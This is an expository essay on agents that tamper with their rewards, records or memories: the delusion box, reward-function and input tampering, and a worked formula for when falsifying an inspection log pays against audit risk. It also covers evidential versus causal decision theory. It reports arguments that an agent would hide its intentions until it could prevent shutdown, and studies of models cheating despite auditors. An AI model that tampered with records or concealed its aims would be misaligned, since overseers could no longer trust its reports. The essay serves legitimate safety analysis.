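*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines which kinds of agent would falsify their own observations if they could. Its agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Nobody can build such an agent, but the model is useful for working out how an agent that makes no mistakes would pursue a given objective.

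The delusion box sits between the world and the agent. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a small program, d. The world produces an observation o, but the agent receives d(o) instead. At first, d leaves observations unchanged. The agent has to discover from experience that the box exists and that it can program the box.

| Agent | Source of its utility | Does it use the box? |
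|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward between 0 and 1 in each observation | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal achieved, the sooner the better | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out environments it had thought possible | Not consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let P be its probability that a delusion box exists, and r the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The first figure exceeds the second when

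P > 1 / (2 − r)

so an agent that expects an honest reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time P passes two-thirds, if not before. The goal-seeking agent needs much less persuasion, because each step of delay halves the value of success. If real success takes ten steps and the box can display it in three, using the box is the better choice once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or less than 1%. The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to produce a sequence it can easily predict, since the real world would cause it to make errors.

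The knowledge-seeking agent is different because the delusion box can't give it the new knowledge it seeks. All environments with a delusion box would give the same output for the same program, so the output can't help the agent tell them apart. To narrow the possibilities further, it has to observe the world. Orseau put this more simply in MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), saying that an agent can't add new knowledge to its environment because it already knows what it would add.

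This exception would not help the factory owner much, since a knowledge-seeking agent's objective does not depend on whether anyone inspects the machines. Ring and Orseau also offer arguments rather than full proofs, and their claim is about a version of the agent that already knows its true environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. Orseau acknowledged in the interview that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. In other environments, it may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever, which one could fairly call self-delusion. He said that a newer agent he was developing with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter did not have this defect.

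Ring and Orseau also considered what an agent does once it controls its own reward. They let the environment rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can lose its ability to operate the box. They argue that, in a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent's best policy is then the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. In the factory example, the agent would fill in the log and then devote itself to keeping its administrator's password.

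### When the agent's own memory is the record

A designer might try to avoid relying on a log by defining the objective over the agent's own history, which nothing can change. But the agent has to store that history somewhere, and *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, a follow-up by Orseau and Ring, examines what happens if the environment, rather than the agent, can edit the stored copy.

A deterministic agent can detect some forgeries. If the stored history contains an action the agent would not have taken after the preceding observations, the history is false. But a careful forgery will pass this check. Suppose the environment lets the agent act for ten steps, deletes the last five, changes the last remaining observation, and then continues. Every action in memory is still one the agent would have taken. The environment can repeat this indefinitely, and the number of undetected changes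 grows in proportion to time.

An agent with a reliable clock would notice the missing steps, but the environment could still replace old memories with false ones of the same length. Orseau and Ring argue that it can do this without limit to a reward-seeking or prediction-seeking agent, because in some environments these agents settle into behaviour that a program can reproduce. The environment can then compute which actions to write into the false history. A knowledge-seeking agent never becomes predictable in this way, so only finitely many changes should escape its notice. Orseau and Ring acknowledge a gap in this argument, since they have not ruled out that systematically rewriting a true history could produce a convincing false one.

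Memory editing also disadvantages an agent that always responds to the same memory with the same action. One of the paper's theorems uses an environment that resets the agent's memory to the same state after each step and gives a reward only when the agent does something different from before. A deterministic agent repeats the same action forever and gets no reward, while an agent that chooses between two actions by tossing a coin gets the reward about half the time.

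Orseau and Ring define an agent that knows its memory may be false. The agent doesn't know what it did before, or even how many steps it has taken, so their formula applies the utility function to the current state of its memory rather than to the true history. As with the January bonus, a backward-looking objective of this kind gives the agent a reason to make its memory show a better past than the real one, if it can influence how the environment edits that memory.

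### Tampering with the function and tampering with its inputs

A score depends on a rule and the data it takes in, and an agent might corrupt either. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use two small grid worlds to separate these cases. In both, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

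In the first grid, two special tiles hold the weights that the reward function gives to diamonds and to rocks. Each weight switches between +1 and −1 when the agent steps on its tile. The weights start out wrong, at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds, and the agent can correct both by visiting a tile that represents the user. An optimal standard agent sets both weights to +1 instead, then collects everything. With two rocks and a diamond in the goal area, it receives a reward of 3, although the intended function would have given −1. Everitt and colleagues call this reward function tampering.

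In the second grid, the reward function is correct and the agent can't change it, but its only input is the agent's view of four tiles. Two other tiles let the agent add a fake diamond or a fake rock to this view. The agent does best by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. This is tampering with the function's inputs, because the function correctly counts diamonds that aren't real. In the factory example, adding twelve entries to the log is also tampering with the inputs, while raising the rate from $100 to $200 per inspection would be tampering with the reward function.

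The path test shows where the two problems lie. The designers want influence to run from the agent's action to the state of the world, and from there to the reward. In the first grid, a second path runs from the action to the weights and then to the reward. In the second grid, the extra path has one more stage:

action → relation between the world and the observation → observation → reward

The log belongs at the third stage. Its entries normally depend on the inspections. The agent breaks that dependence by adding false entries, which improves the observation without changing the world.

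One way to remove the first incentive, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to have the agent evaluate its plans with its current reward function. If that function penalises rocks, the agent gains nothing by switching to one that rewards them. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that foresees how a different function would change its later behaviour has reason to protect the current one, so in the first grid it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if the current function would govern all its later actions has no such reason, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended. This holds if the function influences the world only through the agent's actions and scores only states of the world. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) turns the idea into a practical training method. But using the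 current function does not by itself protect its inputs, because that function will still count a fake diamond.

An agent gains less by corrupting the reward function's inputs if it relies on those inputs too. In the second grid, the agent and the reward function share one view, so an agent that tapes over the lens also loses information it needs for its later actions. If they have separate observations, tampering doesn't deprive the agent of that information, and the net incentive to tamper is stronger. Similarly, a site manager who uses the log to decide which boiler to check next takes a risk by falsifying it, unless he also keeps an accurate private notebook.

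Ring and Orseau's agents differ in the same way. The reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of its observation intact, so it loses no information about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they do lose information. The loss matters most when these agents are mortal, because they then need to see what might threaten them.

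### When falsifying a log pays

The discussion so far has assumed that an agent can falsify the record without effort or risk. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that manipulation then beats every honest action. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, a manipulative action is always available and always yields 1, and honest actions yield at most r, which is less than 1. Manipulation's advantage is then at least 1 − r, however much the agent discounts the future. Real logs are protected and audited, so a more useful calculation includes the effort of gaining access and the chance of discovery.

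In the factory example, the staff carried out forty of last year's fifty-two inspections. The agent has one day, which it can spend either adding false entries to the log or leaving the log alone and doing other work that earns h. B is the bonus for the genuine entries, G is the extra bonus for the false ones, and c is the cost of making the edit. The owner discovers the fraud with probability p and, if so, withholds the whole bonus and charges a fine F. The agent cares only about its expected total.

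Honest work: B + h

Falsifying: (1 − p)(B + G) − pF − c

Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even chance of discovery:

p* = (G − c − h) / (B + G + F)

If discovery is less likely than this, the agent does better by falsifying the log. Let B be $4,000 and G $1,200, as before, and suppose the edit costs $100, a day's honest work earns $300 and there is no fine. Then p* = 800 / 5,200, or about 15%. At a 10% chance of discovery, falsifying is worth 0.9 × $5,200 − $100 = $4,580, against $4,300 for honest work. At 20% it is worth $4,060, which is less than honest work. If the chance of discovery stays at 10%, the owner can also deter the agent by making the edit cost more than $380.

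The owner's response to finding false entries affects the result as much as the audit does. If the owner just strikes them out, the agent risks only G, and the break-even point becomes (G − c − h) / G. The table compares three responses, both after last year's forty inspections and after a year when the staff carried out none and the agent invents all fifty-two.

| Owner's response to discovery | Break-even chance, forty real inspections | Break-even chance, none |
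|---|---|---|
| Strikes out the false entries | 67% | 92% |
| Withholds the whole bonus | 15% | 92% |
| Withholds the bonus and charges $4,800 | 8% | 48% |

The threat of losing the bonus works well on an agent that has had a good year, but it can't deter one that has no bonus to lose. It is therefore weakest when the real past was worst, which is when the owner most needs an accurate log. The limit of fifty-two entries also helps the owner, because without it G could grow indefinitely, and p* would approach 100% unless larger frauds were easier to spot.

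The formula treats p as fixed, but a capable agent could lower it. The owner discovers a fraud by comparing the log with some other record, and the agent may be able to edit that record too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that, since people might shut down an agent they caught tampering, the agent would do best to behave well and hide its intentions until it could prevent them from interfering. If so, good behaviour under a strict audit may show only that p is still above p*.

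The formula also assumes that the agent finds the best policy, but real training often fails to find it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents in a grid world to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They earned reward for the task and for relieving three simulated needs, and one action reset all the needs at once. The reset tampers with inputs, since it changes the values that the reward function reads. An episode that fails the task can earn at most 0.75, and Metoyer found a successful route worth more than that on each of 200 sampled layouts. The best policy uses the reset once or twice and also completes the task. But with the reset available, 2 of 80 training runs learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

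Metoyer also measured how large a penalty for using the reset was needed to restore the task. In a simplified version of the grid, an ideal agent stops using the reset when the penalty per use exceeds 0.0114 if the needs grow slowly, or 0.035 if they grow faster. In training, a penalty of 0.01 left 17 of 20 runs failing, while a penalty of 0.1 restored the task in every run. A penalty just above the theoretical break-even point may therefore be too small for a trained agent. The owner can't count on a warning to deter an agent either. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026), telling language models that a human auditor would review every file change had no statistically significant effect on cheating after correction for multiple testing.

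### An agent that treats the log as evidence

The obvious objection is that this view confuses what an agent can observe with what it values. People know about distant events only through evidence, but they can still care about the events themselves. A parent who wants a child to be safe at school would not be satisfied by forging a letter from the teacher. An agent could likewise care how many inspections took place last year and use the log only to estimate that number. If it believes there were forty and adds twelve false entries, it still believes there were forty, so it has gained nothing and has made the log less reliable.

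An agent can coherently care about the inspections themselves rather than the log entries, so the view is false as a claim about every possible agent. It is harder to say what a design would need in order to produce such an agent. The agent must have a model of the world in which the inspections and the entries are separate quantities, and its objective must attach to the inspections. It must also judge each plan by what it believes now. An agent that valued its own future opinion of the inspections could forge the entries and erase its memory of doing so, because the forgery would later mislead it into a favourable opinion. The model must also be accurate, because an agent that mistakes the log for the inspections will tamper with the log. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this last requirement but doesn't treat it as a special weakness, since an agent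 with a bad model faces simpler dangers. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while drying its hair. Reward functions computed from the agent's beliefs, or from its whole history, are attempts to meet these requirements.

Training on a score doesn't provide the second requirement, the attachment to the inspections, because the score comes from the log and past payments fit both objectives equally well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent would be correct to conclude that its reward had always come from a memory location, but the same payments are also consistent with an agent that learned to care about inspections. Which objective a trained agent acquires depends on something besides the payments, such as its design, its earlier training or how easily it can represent each objective.

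An agent that is unsure which objective is right can still have reason to tamper, and an objective about the past makes this more likely. Suppose the agent gives probability q to the hypothesis that its objective counts log entries and 1 − q to the hypothesis that it counts inspections. Ignoring the chance of discovery, false entries gain $1,200 under the first hypothesis and nothing under the second, and they cost $400 in effort and lost work under both. The agent falsifies the log if q × $1,200 exceeds $400, or when q is above one-third. If the edit costs nothing and there is no other work to do, any q above zero is enough. With an objective about this year's inspections, the agent could instead carry out and log a real inspection, which counts under both hypotheses, but no honest act in January can add to last year's total.

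## The view that acting for good news about the past is a mistake

An agent that cares about last year's inspections, and uses the log only as evidence of them, gains nothing by forging entries. It may still spend $200 on the January fire drill, because holding one would be good news about last year. Causal decision theorists regard spending money for that reason as a mistake in reasoning, whatever the agent values. The philosopher David Lewis gave the mistake its usual name in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), where he accused the older, non-causal theory of commending "an irrational policy of managing the news".

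### Two ways to value an act

The older theory, which Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1965, ranks acts by their desirability, meaning how well the agent would expect things to go if it learned that it had performed the act. Jeffrey saw no effective difference between preferring one act to another and preferring it as an item of news, "for you make the news" (quoted in Gallow 2020, *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*). An agent choosing between two acts is deciding which of two reports about itself will be true, and it seems perverse to choose the report it would be sorrier to hear. Jeffrey's theory also doesn't use the idea of causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this appeals to theorists who distrust causation because nobody has defined it in terms of what people can observe.

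Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered Jeffrey in 1978, developing an idea from a letter Robert Stalnaker wrote to Lewis in 1972. They distinguished V, which measures an act's value as news, from U, which measures how effectively the act serves the agent's goals. EDT maximises V. U uses the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to perform the act, the state would obtain". On Stalnaker's account, this conditional is true if the state obtains in the nearest possible world where the agent performs the act.

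In the nearest world where the agent holds the fire drill, last year went just as it actually did. The drill costs $200, so holding it has a U $200 lower than skipping it, although its V is $800 higher. Gibbard and Harper argued that U is the genuine expected utility.

Lewis accepted that the non-causal theory works when the causal relations are right for it, as they very often are. Studying makes a student more likely to pass, so it is good news that the student has studied. Maximizing V and maximizing U lead to different acts only when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause.

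EDT can recommend acting for good news about the past even when the act is only weak evidence of it. In Gallow's version of Newcomb's problem, a game-show contestant may open door 1, which hides $1,000,000 or nothing, or open both door 1 and door 2, which hides $10,000. The producers put the million behind door 1 if their software predicted that the contestant would leave door 2 shut, and the software is right only 51% of the time. Opening door 1 alone has a news value of 0.51 × $1,000,000 = $510,000. Opening both has a news value of 0.49 × $1,010,000 + 0.51 × $10,000 = $500,000. EDT therefore recommends forgoing the $10,000, although the prediction is hardly better than a coin toss. In the factory example, complete inspections are worth $5,000, so an EDT agent would hold the $200 drill if doing so raised the probability of complete inspections by more than four percentage points.

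Most decision theorists now favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, according to *Tournament Decision Theory*, though other people's intuitions are split. Medical cases tend to produce firmer verdicts. *Egan and Agents* borrows one from the philosopher Huw Price, in which an imaginary condition makes people eat chocolate and later gives them a migraine. Someone who gives up chocolate on EDT's advice loses a pleasure and gets the migraine just as often. Lewis likened this to the policy of an ostrich, which gives up something good without preventing the harm.

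### Knowing one's own inclinations

Ellery Eells, who defended EDT in the 1980s, denied that it implies such advice for an agent that knows itself well. In the chocolate case, the condition can influence the choice only through what the person believes and wants. Someone who notices the craving, which philosophers call a tickle, already has the bad news about the condition, and eating the chocolate provides no further evidence of it.

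This tickle defence works for the fire drill if the agent can read its own configuration file. Suppose thorough agents complete all their inspections with probability 0.9 and careless ones with probability 0.5, and that an agent is 75% likely to be thorough if it holds a drill and 25% likely if it skips it. The probability that all inspections were completed is then 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.8 if the agent holds the drill and 0.6 if it skips it. This difference made EDT favour the drill. But once the agent has read in the file that it is thorough, the probability is 0.9 whether or not it holds the drill, so EDT now recommends skipping it.

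Eells also applied the idea to deliberation. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) describes an agent that calculates the desirability of each act, leans towards one, and then recalculates taking that leaning into account. Gallow agrees that such self-observation will sometimes break the correlation between an act and a past event, but denies that it always will. An agent may lack access to its own beliefs and desires, or may know them without knowing exactly how they will lead to a choice. It may even act without deliberating, and EDT can still evaluate an act that no tickle preceded. A trained neural network may well lack the access that Eells requires, since it has no record it can check to find out how thorough it is.

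The dispute continues. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that introspection can break the correlation in Newcomb's problem when rational deliberation is properly understood. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) replies that his approach needs further, questionable assumptions in a problem where a traveller tries to avoid Death, who has probably predicted where the traveller will go.

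Yudkowsky and Soares reject EDT, but they think some of the traditional examples used against it are unfair. One concerns a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. If everyone follows EDT, nobody smokes, so smoking can't be correlated with the lesion. The fire drill example has a similar weakness. If all the agents, including the careless ones, reason by EDT and hold the drill, holding it is no longer a sign of thoroughness.

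Self-knowledge can also lead an EDT agent to a worse choice. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent that can take either $1 or $100 and knows that it almost always takes the $1. Very occasionally a cosmic ray reverses its choice, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Taking the $100 is therefore a sign that a ray has struck, so under EDT the agent takes the $1, which confirms its belief about itself.

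### A letter about termites

Critics of EDT wanted a case that the tickle defence could not answer. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) supplied one in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. In Yudkowsky and Soares's later retelling, a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but strictly honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house has termites or she will pay, but not both. The case is called XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or". In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the word "blackmail", since the predictor did not cause the termites and threatens nothing.

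Assume the predictor never errs and the prior probability of termites is 1%. The homeowner's policy for answering the letter then determines the cases in which it arrives.

| | She pays if she gets the letter | She refuses if she gets the letter |
|---|---|---|
| No termites (99%) | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses nothing |
| Termites (1%) | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000,000 |
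| Average loss | $10,990 | $10,000 |

A policy of paying costs an extra 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 on average and leaves the number of infested houses unchanged. But a homeowner who follows EDT pays once the letter has arrived. Given the letter, if she pays, the house has no termites and she loses $1,000, and if she refuses, it has termites and she loses $1,000,000. A homeowner who follows CDT assigns some probability p to termites when she reads the letter, and treats p as unaffected by her decision. Paying has an expected cost of $1,000,000p + $1,000 and refusing has an expected cost of $1,000,000p, so she refuses.

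EDT's advice is better before the letter arrives. Neither policy is evidence about termites at that stage, so an EDT homeowner prefers the policy of refusing and would spend up to $990 to bind herself to it. If she doesn't bind herself, she will later pay for good news, even though she could have foreseen that a policy of paying was a bad deal.

The loss is much larger with Soares and Fallenstein's original numbers. Their agent is a share-trading AI that assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict its behaviour from its source code asks for $100 million on the same terms. A policy of refusing costs 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million on average. A policy of paying adds an average of 0.996 × $100 million in payments, for a total of $100.2 million.

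The tickle defence fails here because the letter ties the payment to the termites. Even if a homeowner knows all her beliefs and desires, and knows that she is about to pay, refusing would still mean that she has termites. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that she will refuse only if she gives paying a probability of exactly zero, because EDT then cannot evaluate the option of paying.

A similar letter would work on the factory's agent. The sender would write only if either last year's inspections were incomplete or the agent will pay, but not both. An EDT agent that values complete inspections at $5,000 would pay any smaller sum. The sender only needs to know whether the inspections were complete and how the agent will respond, and doesn't need to alter the past.

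### Paying to rig a light

In both the drill and the termite case, the EDT agent wastes money but does not tamper with the records. Isaacs and Levinstein devised a case in which such an agent has an incentive to corrupt a record. An organisation abducts a man called John and tosses a fair coin in private. If it lands heads, his captors will eventually free him unharmed, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. Before he learns the result, they put him through two rounds of a procedure. In each round, a light indicates the result with 90% accuracy, flashing green for heads and red for tails.

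If John sees green, he has nothing to decide. If he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it shows red in any later round. Paying in the second round has no effect because there is no later round. The captors erase his memory after the first round, so he never knows which round he is in. He now sees red, and he is certain that he will make the same choice whenever he sees it.

If John is someone who doesn't pay, the red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, the second light will be red whatever the coin showed, so the sequence is either red-red or green-red. After red-red, the chance of torture is 90%, because only the first flash carried information. After green-red, it is 50%, because both flashes carried information and they cancel out. John can't tell which sequence he is in, so his probability of torture is between 50% and 90%. Paying therefore lowers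 that probability, and if he cares enough about avoiding torture, he should pay according to EDT.

Under both CDT and FDT, John should keep his dollar, because the coin has already been tossed and neither the payment nor his way of deciding influenced the toss.

This argument depends on an assumption about self-locating belief, which is belief about who or when one is. Some philosophers accept the Relevance Limiting Thesis, under which evidence such as "I see red now" should count only as "I see red at least once" when someone is working out what the world is like. John then learns from a red light only that the sequence was not green-green. Whether or not he pays, the chance of at least one red is 0.59, and the chance of tails and at least one red is 0.495. His probability of torture is therefore 0.495 / 0.59, or about 84%, in both cases, so paying brings no good news.

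Like most specialists, Isaacs and Levinstein think the thesis is false, and they describe a peculiar consequence of it. If the captors replaced each green flash with the sequence green, green, red, and each red flash with green, red, red, John would be sure to see both colours at least once. The thesis would then imply that he learns nothing about the coin from the lights, although one sequence is nine times as likely after heads as after tails.

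They also avoided the dispute by adapting a device from the philosopher Michael Titelbaum. A second fair coin decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse. John can no longer have the same experience twice, so even supporters of the thesis must accept that he should update in the ordinary way. Suppose he sees a dim red light. The table gives the chance of a dim red light in each of the four equally likely combinations of the two tosses.

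| | He never pays | He pays whenever he sees red |
|---|---|---|
| Tails, dim light first | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Tails, dim light second | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Heads, dim light first | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Heads, dim light second | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Sum over tails ÷ sum over all four | 1.80 / 2.00 = 0.900 | 1.89 / 2.18 ≈ 0.867 |

Rigging the light matters only when it would otherwise have gone from red to green. That sequence has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 after tails and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 after heads, so rigging adds the same number of red lights to tails worlds and heads worlds. Heads worlds had far fewer to begin with, so a red light becomes weaker evidence of tails. If John regards torture as equivalent to losing $1,000,000, the drop in its probability from 0.9 to 0.867 is worth about $33,000 to him as news, and he pays one or two dollars for it.

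### Caring about the event and corrupting the record

John cares whether the coin landed tails, because that decides whether his captors torture him. He doesn't care what colour the light is. His objective depends on the coin toss itself, he understands how the device works, and he judges his options by his current beliefs. Such an agent should have no use for a false record, yet under EDT John pays to rig the light.

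Under the path test, there is no instrumental control incentive here, because no arrow runs from the light to the torture. But John pays because of what the payment indicates about the torture, even though it doesn't affect it.

Unexpectedly, John also makes the light report bad news more often than it should, which makes each red flash weaker evidence, whereas a cheating site manager makes the log look better than what happened. An owner who audited only for flattering records would miss John's corruption.

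John's situation is contrived, but an AI agent could easily share its main features. A program may start each session with no memory of earlier ones, but with information that the same program handles them all. Isaacs and Levinstein also mention a variant that doesn't require memory loss, in which John has a twin and each is sure that the other will make the same choice. Two copies of one program could be in that position.

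The Torture case appeared in March 2024, and no evidentialist seems to have published a reply to it as of late 2026. But several older defences apply to it, and Isaacs and Levinstein discuss most of them.

They argue that the tickle defence fails because John's evidence comes from his choice, not from any feeling beforehand. A second defence, which plausibly succeeds, requires acts to be ratifiable, meaning that an act must still look best to an agent that has already decided on it. If John has decided to pay, that decision is already evidence that he decides the same way in the other round. Handing over the dollar adds no further good news, so he would do better to keep it, and paying is not ratifiable. The termite letter is different because the news depends on the payment itself. A homeowner who has decided to pay must still fear that the house has termites if she fails to pay.

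Isaacs and Levinstein concede in a footnote that requiring acts to be ratifiable would probably change EDT's verdict on John. They are sceptical of the requirement because in some problems it forbids every available act. A designer who relied on it would still need a separate remedy for the termite letter.

In 2021 Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of EDT, proposed reserving the charge of behaving like an ostrich for a theory that would recommend manipulating one's own beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. EDT does not recommend the pill, since taking it is no evidence that things are fantastic. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but say that the Torture case reveals a flaw in EDT whatever one calls it. An AI agent that valued its own future opinion of the inspections would take the pill, while an EDT agent that valued the inspections themselves would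 not, though it might still rig the light.

An evidentialist has one more reply, because the argument from the bright and dim lights works only if John treats his choice under a dim red light as evidence of what he does under a bright one. If his choice were evidence only about dim red lights, of which he sees at most one, his probability of torture would stay at 0.9 and he would keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein stipulate that he decides the same way whenever he sees red. Conitzer (2015) makes a similar assumption explicit in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. The paper constructs a set of bets that an evidentialist with interrupted memory will accept although they guarantee a loss, but the argument works only if an act is evidence about what the agent would do with different but "symmetric" information. An evidentialist could resist both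 arguments by denying that acts provide such evidence, though it's natural to assume they do for a program that knows it will respond to a dim red light and a bright one in the same way.

Isaacs and Levinstein contrast John's payment with a more literal kind of ostrich behaviour, paying to avoid looking. Before a round of Newcomb's problem, the experimenters say they will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An EDT agent knows that it would take both boxes once it had seen the contents, and that a reliable predictor would have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. It therefore pays to stay ignorant. This payment prevents a later choice that the agent now considers bad, whereas John's payment only lets him avoid bad news. Even so, an agent that will pay to keep a record closed could be a problem for an owner who wants it to read the log.

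### Who ends up richer

EDT's defenders traditionally answer that one-boxers get the million, which Lewis called the "why ain'cha rich" argument. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out a version by Ahmed and Huw Price. They argue that one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing and that everyone can see this, so CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse.

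Causal decision theorists reply that the comparison mixes people who had different opportunities. Among people whose opaque boxes hold the same amount, two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can recommend that people become disposed to one-box before the prediction, yet still hold that one-boxing is irrational when they actually choose.

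Isaacs and Levinstein reverse the argument. They compare 200 captives who never pay with 200 who always do, assuming that half of each group draw tails. The captors torture 100 people in each group. On average, the non-payers see 200 red lights, of which 180 flash for people who drew tails. The payers see 218, of which 189 flash for people who drew tails. The payers have fewer cases of torture per red light, but only because they have paid $218 to see 18 more red lights.

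Isaacs and Levinstein's analogy is a company that warns its customers the day before a migraine and, for an extra fee, sends random false warnings as well. Each warning is then less alarming, but customers who pay the fee have just as many migraines. EDT doesn't recommend paying for future false warnings, but it does treat learning that one has already paid as good news, because a warning received today is then less likely to be genuine. They say that EDT in effect recommends paying now to get evidence of having paid in the past.

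Weatherson doubts that average winnings can settle the matter for either side, and gives a game in which EDT does worse than one version of CDT. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon, which has already predicted the player's strategy but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. The player's payoffs are these:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
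|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, any sensible player says "Up", and the demon can predict this. After tails, an EDT player says "Down". The demon has predicted that too, so it guesses correctly every time, and the player gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A player who follows Gallow's theory, a version of CDT that weighs how much each act would improve matters, says "Up" after tails as well. The announcement is then the same after heads and tails, so the demon has to guess at random, and the player averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

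Ian Wells had already published a game in which EDT foreseeably does worse than CDT. Ahmed objected that the EDT and CDT players in Wells's game do not face the same problem, because they expect to make different choices later. Weatherson built the coin game partly to avoid this objection. After tails, all players have the same beliefs about what would have happened after heads, and they differ only over what to say next.

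Weatherson does not present the game as a refutation of EDT. If the top prize is x instead of 400, Gallow's theory averages (108 + x) / 4, which is less than 42 whenever x is below 60. But x doesn't affect what either theory advises after tails, which is the only point where they disagree. By the same reasoning, the number of tortured captives is a good answer to evidentialists who appeal to one-boxers' winnings, but it doesn't show that CDT is correct.

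Average winnings show which theory it would have been best to adopt at the outset. Someone already holding the termite letter can no longer make that choice, but the designer of an AI agent can. The designer has good reason to compare averages, as long as the comparison covers the situations the agent is likely to face. An agent that will receive many termite letters should refuse to pay, while the best design for the coin game depends on whether the top prize is above or below 60.

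## The view that a choice can rationally bear on the past

Causal decision theorists reject choosing an act because it would be good news about the past, since nobody can affect what has already happened. Their opponents agree that nobody can change the past, but think an agent should still consider what its choice implies about it. The opponents' clearest case involves two copies of one computer program.

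### Two copies of one program

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. Someone runs two copies of such a program in separate simulated rooms with identical contents. Each copy cares only about its own money and can either take $1,000 or have $1,000,000 sent to the other copy. The two can't communicate.

The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with the other copy's choice in place of the forecast. Whatever the other copy does, taking the $1,000 leaves a copy $1,000 better off, so under CDT each copy should take it. But the copies run the same code on the same input, so they always make the same choice, and each receives $1,000 if they both take it or $1,000,000 if they both decline.

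Suppose a copy starts out 99% sure that the other will take the $1,000. Under CDT, sending the million is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, and taking the $1,000 is worth $11,000. But a copy that sends the million is certain to receive a million, so $10,000 is a strange value for sending it. CDT gives this value because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it treats isolated players' choices as independent.

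The copies don't need to run at the same time. An engineer could run one on Monday and the other on Friday, and set the clocks in both rooms to the same date. Monday's choice is then a past event when Friday's copy deliberates, but the argument for sending the million is just as good. Suppose the engineer offers Friday's copy a prize if the word it writes on its whiteboard differs from the word Monday's copy wrote. Friday's copy will fail every time. It can write any word it chooses, and Monday's copy will turn out to have written the same one, even though Friday's choice doesn't change what Monday's copy wrote.

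This guarantee holds only if the copies' inputs match. If a light tells Friday's copy that the other has already chosen, the copies have seen different things and may choose differently. An EDT agent can still have reason to send the million when the match is imperfect. Let q be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice as this one, whichever that is. Sending is then worth q × $1,000,000 and taking is worth (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so an EDT agent sends the million if q exceeds 0.5005.

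In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers can say that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. Nobody gives such rewards in the case discussed here. Some defenders of causal decision theory (CDT) try to justify taking one box on causal grounds. If the predictor works by running a simulation, the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation, and if it is, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the opaque box. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, cares only about the real agent's money, and is 99% sure that both will take one box. Under CDT, taking one box is then worth $995,005 and taking both is worth $495,505.

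This works only if the simulation cares about money that someone else will receive. If each version wants money for itself and the simulation will never receive any, taking both boxes is again better under CDT. The two copies are selfish in this way, so although each may be unsure which copy it is, under CDT it does better to take the $1,000 in either case.

### Two meanings of control

People who say that Friday's copy "controls" Monday's choice may mean one of two things. On the evidential reading, an agent controls a past event if the event's probability, given everything the agent knows, depends on which act it performs. The connection can be a shared program, a shared upbringing or anything else that makes the act informative about the event.

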